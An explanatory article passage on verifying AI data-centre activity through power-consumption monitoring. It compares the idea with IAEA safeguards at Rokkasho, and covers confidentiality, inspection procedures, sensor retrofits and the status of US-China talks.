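Like the valve data from Tokai's first computerised system, power readings from an AI site could reveal commercial know-how. They could show when a company was training a model, how long each step took and how busy its chips were.

Scher and Thiergart expect the readings to reveal little about the content a model processes. A model answering questions about sports, for example, should look much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity, so inspectors could watch it answer harmless questions and never see the sensitive ones. Their expectation seems plausible for slow readings, but the numbers a chip multiplies affect its power draw, so very fast readings might reveal something about those numbers. Storing only summary features, or reporting only whether the work matched its reference, would reduce this risk.

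The supporting checks expose far more, because inspectors who read the code could learn a company's most valuable methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest having these inspectors live on site, with limited contact with their home countries, until what they know is out of date.

To allow re-running, the operator also has to keep training data or users' questions, which might include medical or classified information. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data costs only around 0.01% as much as processing it, but some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't keep such data. Possible compromises include keeping it for only a few days or storing a small random sample.

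The trusted cluster is the counterpart of the laboratory that the IAEA and Japan share at Rokkasho. It would be harder to set up, because the model itself may have to be loaded onto it and either side might suspect the other of tampering with the chips. Scher and Thiergart think solving this could take years of collaboration.

### Who investigates an alarm?

When Rokkasho's software raises an alarm, inspectors from an established agency can examine the readings, question the operator and perhaps take a sample of the solution. No such agency exists for AI, and a computation leaves no material to sample, so investigators would depend on stored records and on re-running the computations.

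Baker and colleagues consider inspections by a rival government or by a third party. Operators might find a third party easier to trust, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. In either case, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts. If the answer didn't settle the matter, inspectors could examine the suspect chips more closely, ask for access to code, and in an extreme case demand that the cluster be switched off while they investigated.

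Most alarms would have to end at the first step. An operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration, and even the low false-alarm rate in Kimpson's test would produce too many alarms for inspectors to handle at a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the system and what would trigger a response.

### Building sensors in or adding them later

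Rokkasho's expensive refits are a good argument for planning sensors during construction. Designers of an AI site could leave space in each server, run protected cables and put the meter on the chip side of any battery that smooths the power. Inspectors could also check the building for hidden rooms while the walls were still open, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

An agreement would have to cover the millions of chips already in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so external sensors are an attractive alternative if existing chips lack trustworthy security features. Scher and Thiergart think mass-producing the sensors could take months to years but wouldn't require much new technology.

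Meters on servers or racks seem more realistic for existing sites, while chip-level sensors could be designed into new ones. Monitoring only new sites would leave out the chips already in use. Fitting sensors everywhere at once would be risky because a flaw could affect all of them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects, followed by test attacks from expert security teams, before large-scale manufacture.

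### Has anyone agreed to it?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a government or company agreeing to let foreign inspectors monitor an AI site's power, or trying it at a working site. Companies measure the power of their own clusters, but for engineering reasons. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, and better tools would let them restart.

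Amodo Design hosts chips fitted with sensors for security research, including the one Kimpson measured. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where technical participants became more interested in building small demonstrations of network taps and secure verification clusters. They thought off-the-shelf parts could come fairly close to what a treaty would need, but they were still deciding on plans.

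The United States and China have begun official talks on AI, but apparently not on this kind of monitoring. Before a September 2026 meeting, the US wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). That is a different task from monitoring data centres. Later that month the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government's description of them, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions verification. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

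Researchers have gone further than the governments. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine what the two countries could verify together and the limits of doing so. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, uses the history of nuclear arms control to argue for starting the technical work even if an agreement looks unlikely. The paper also proposes an exchange between verification experts, somewhat like the forum that advised on Rokkasho.
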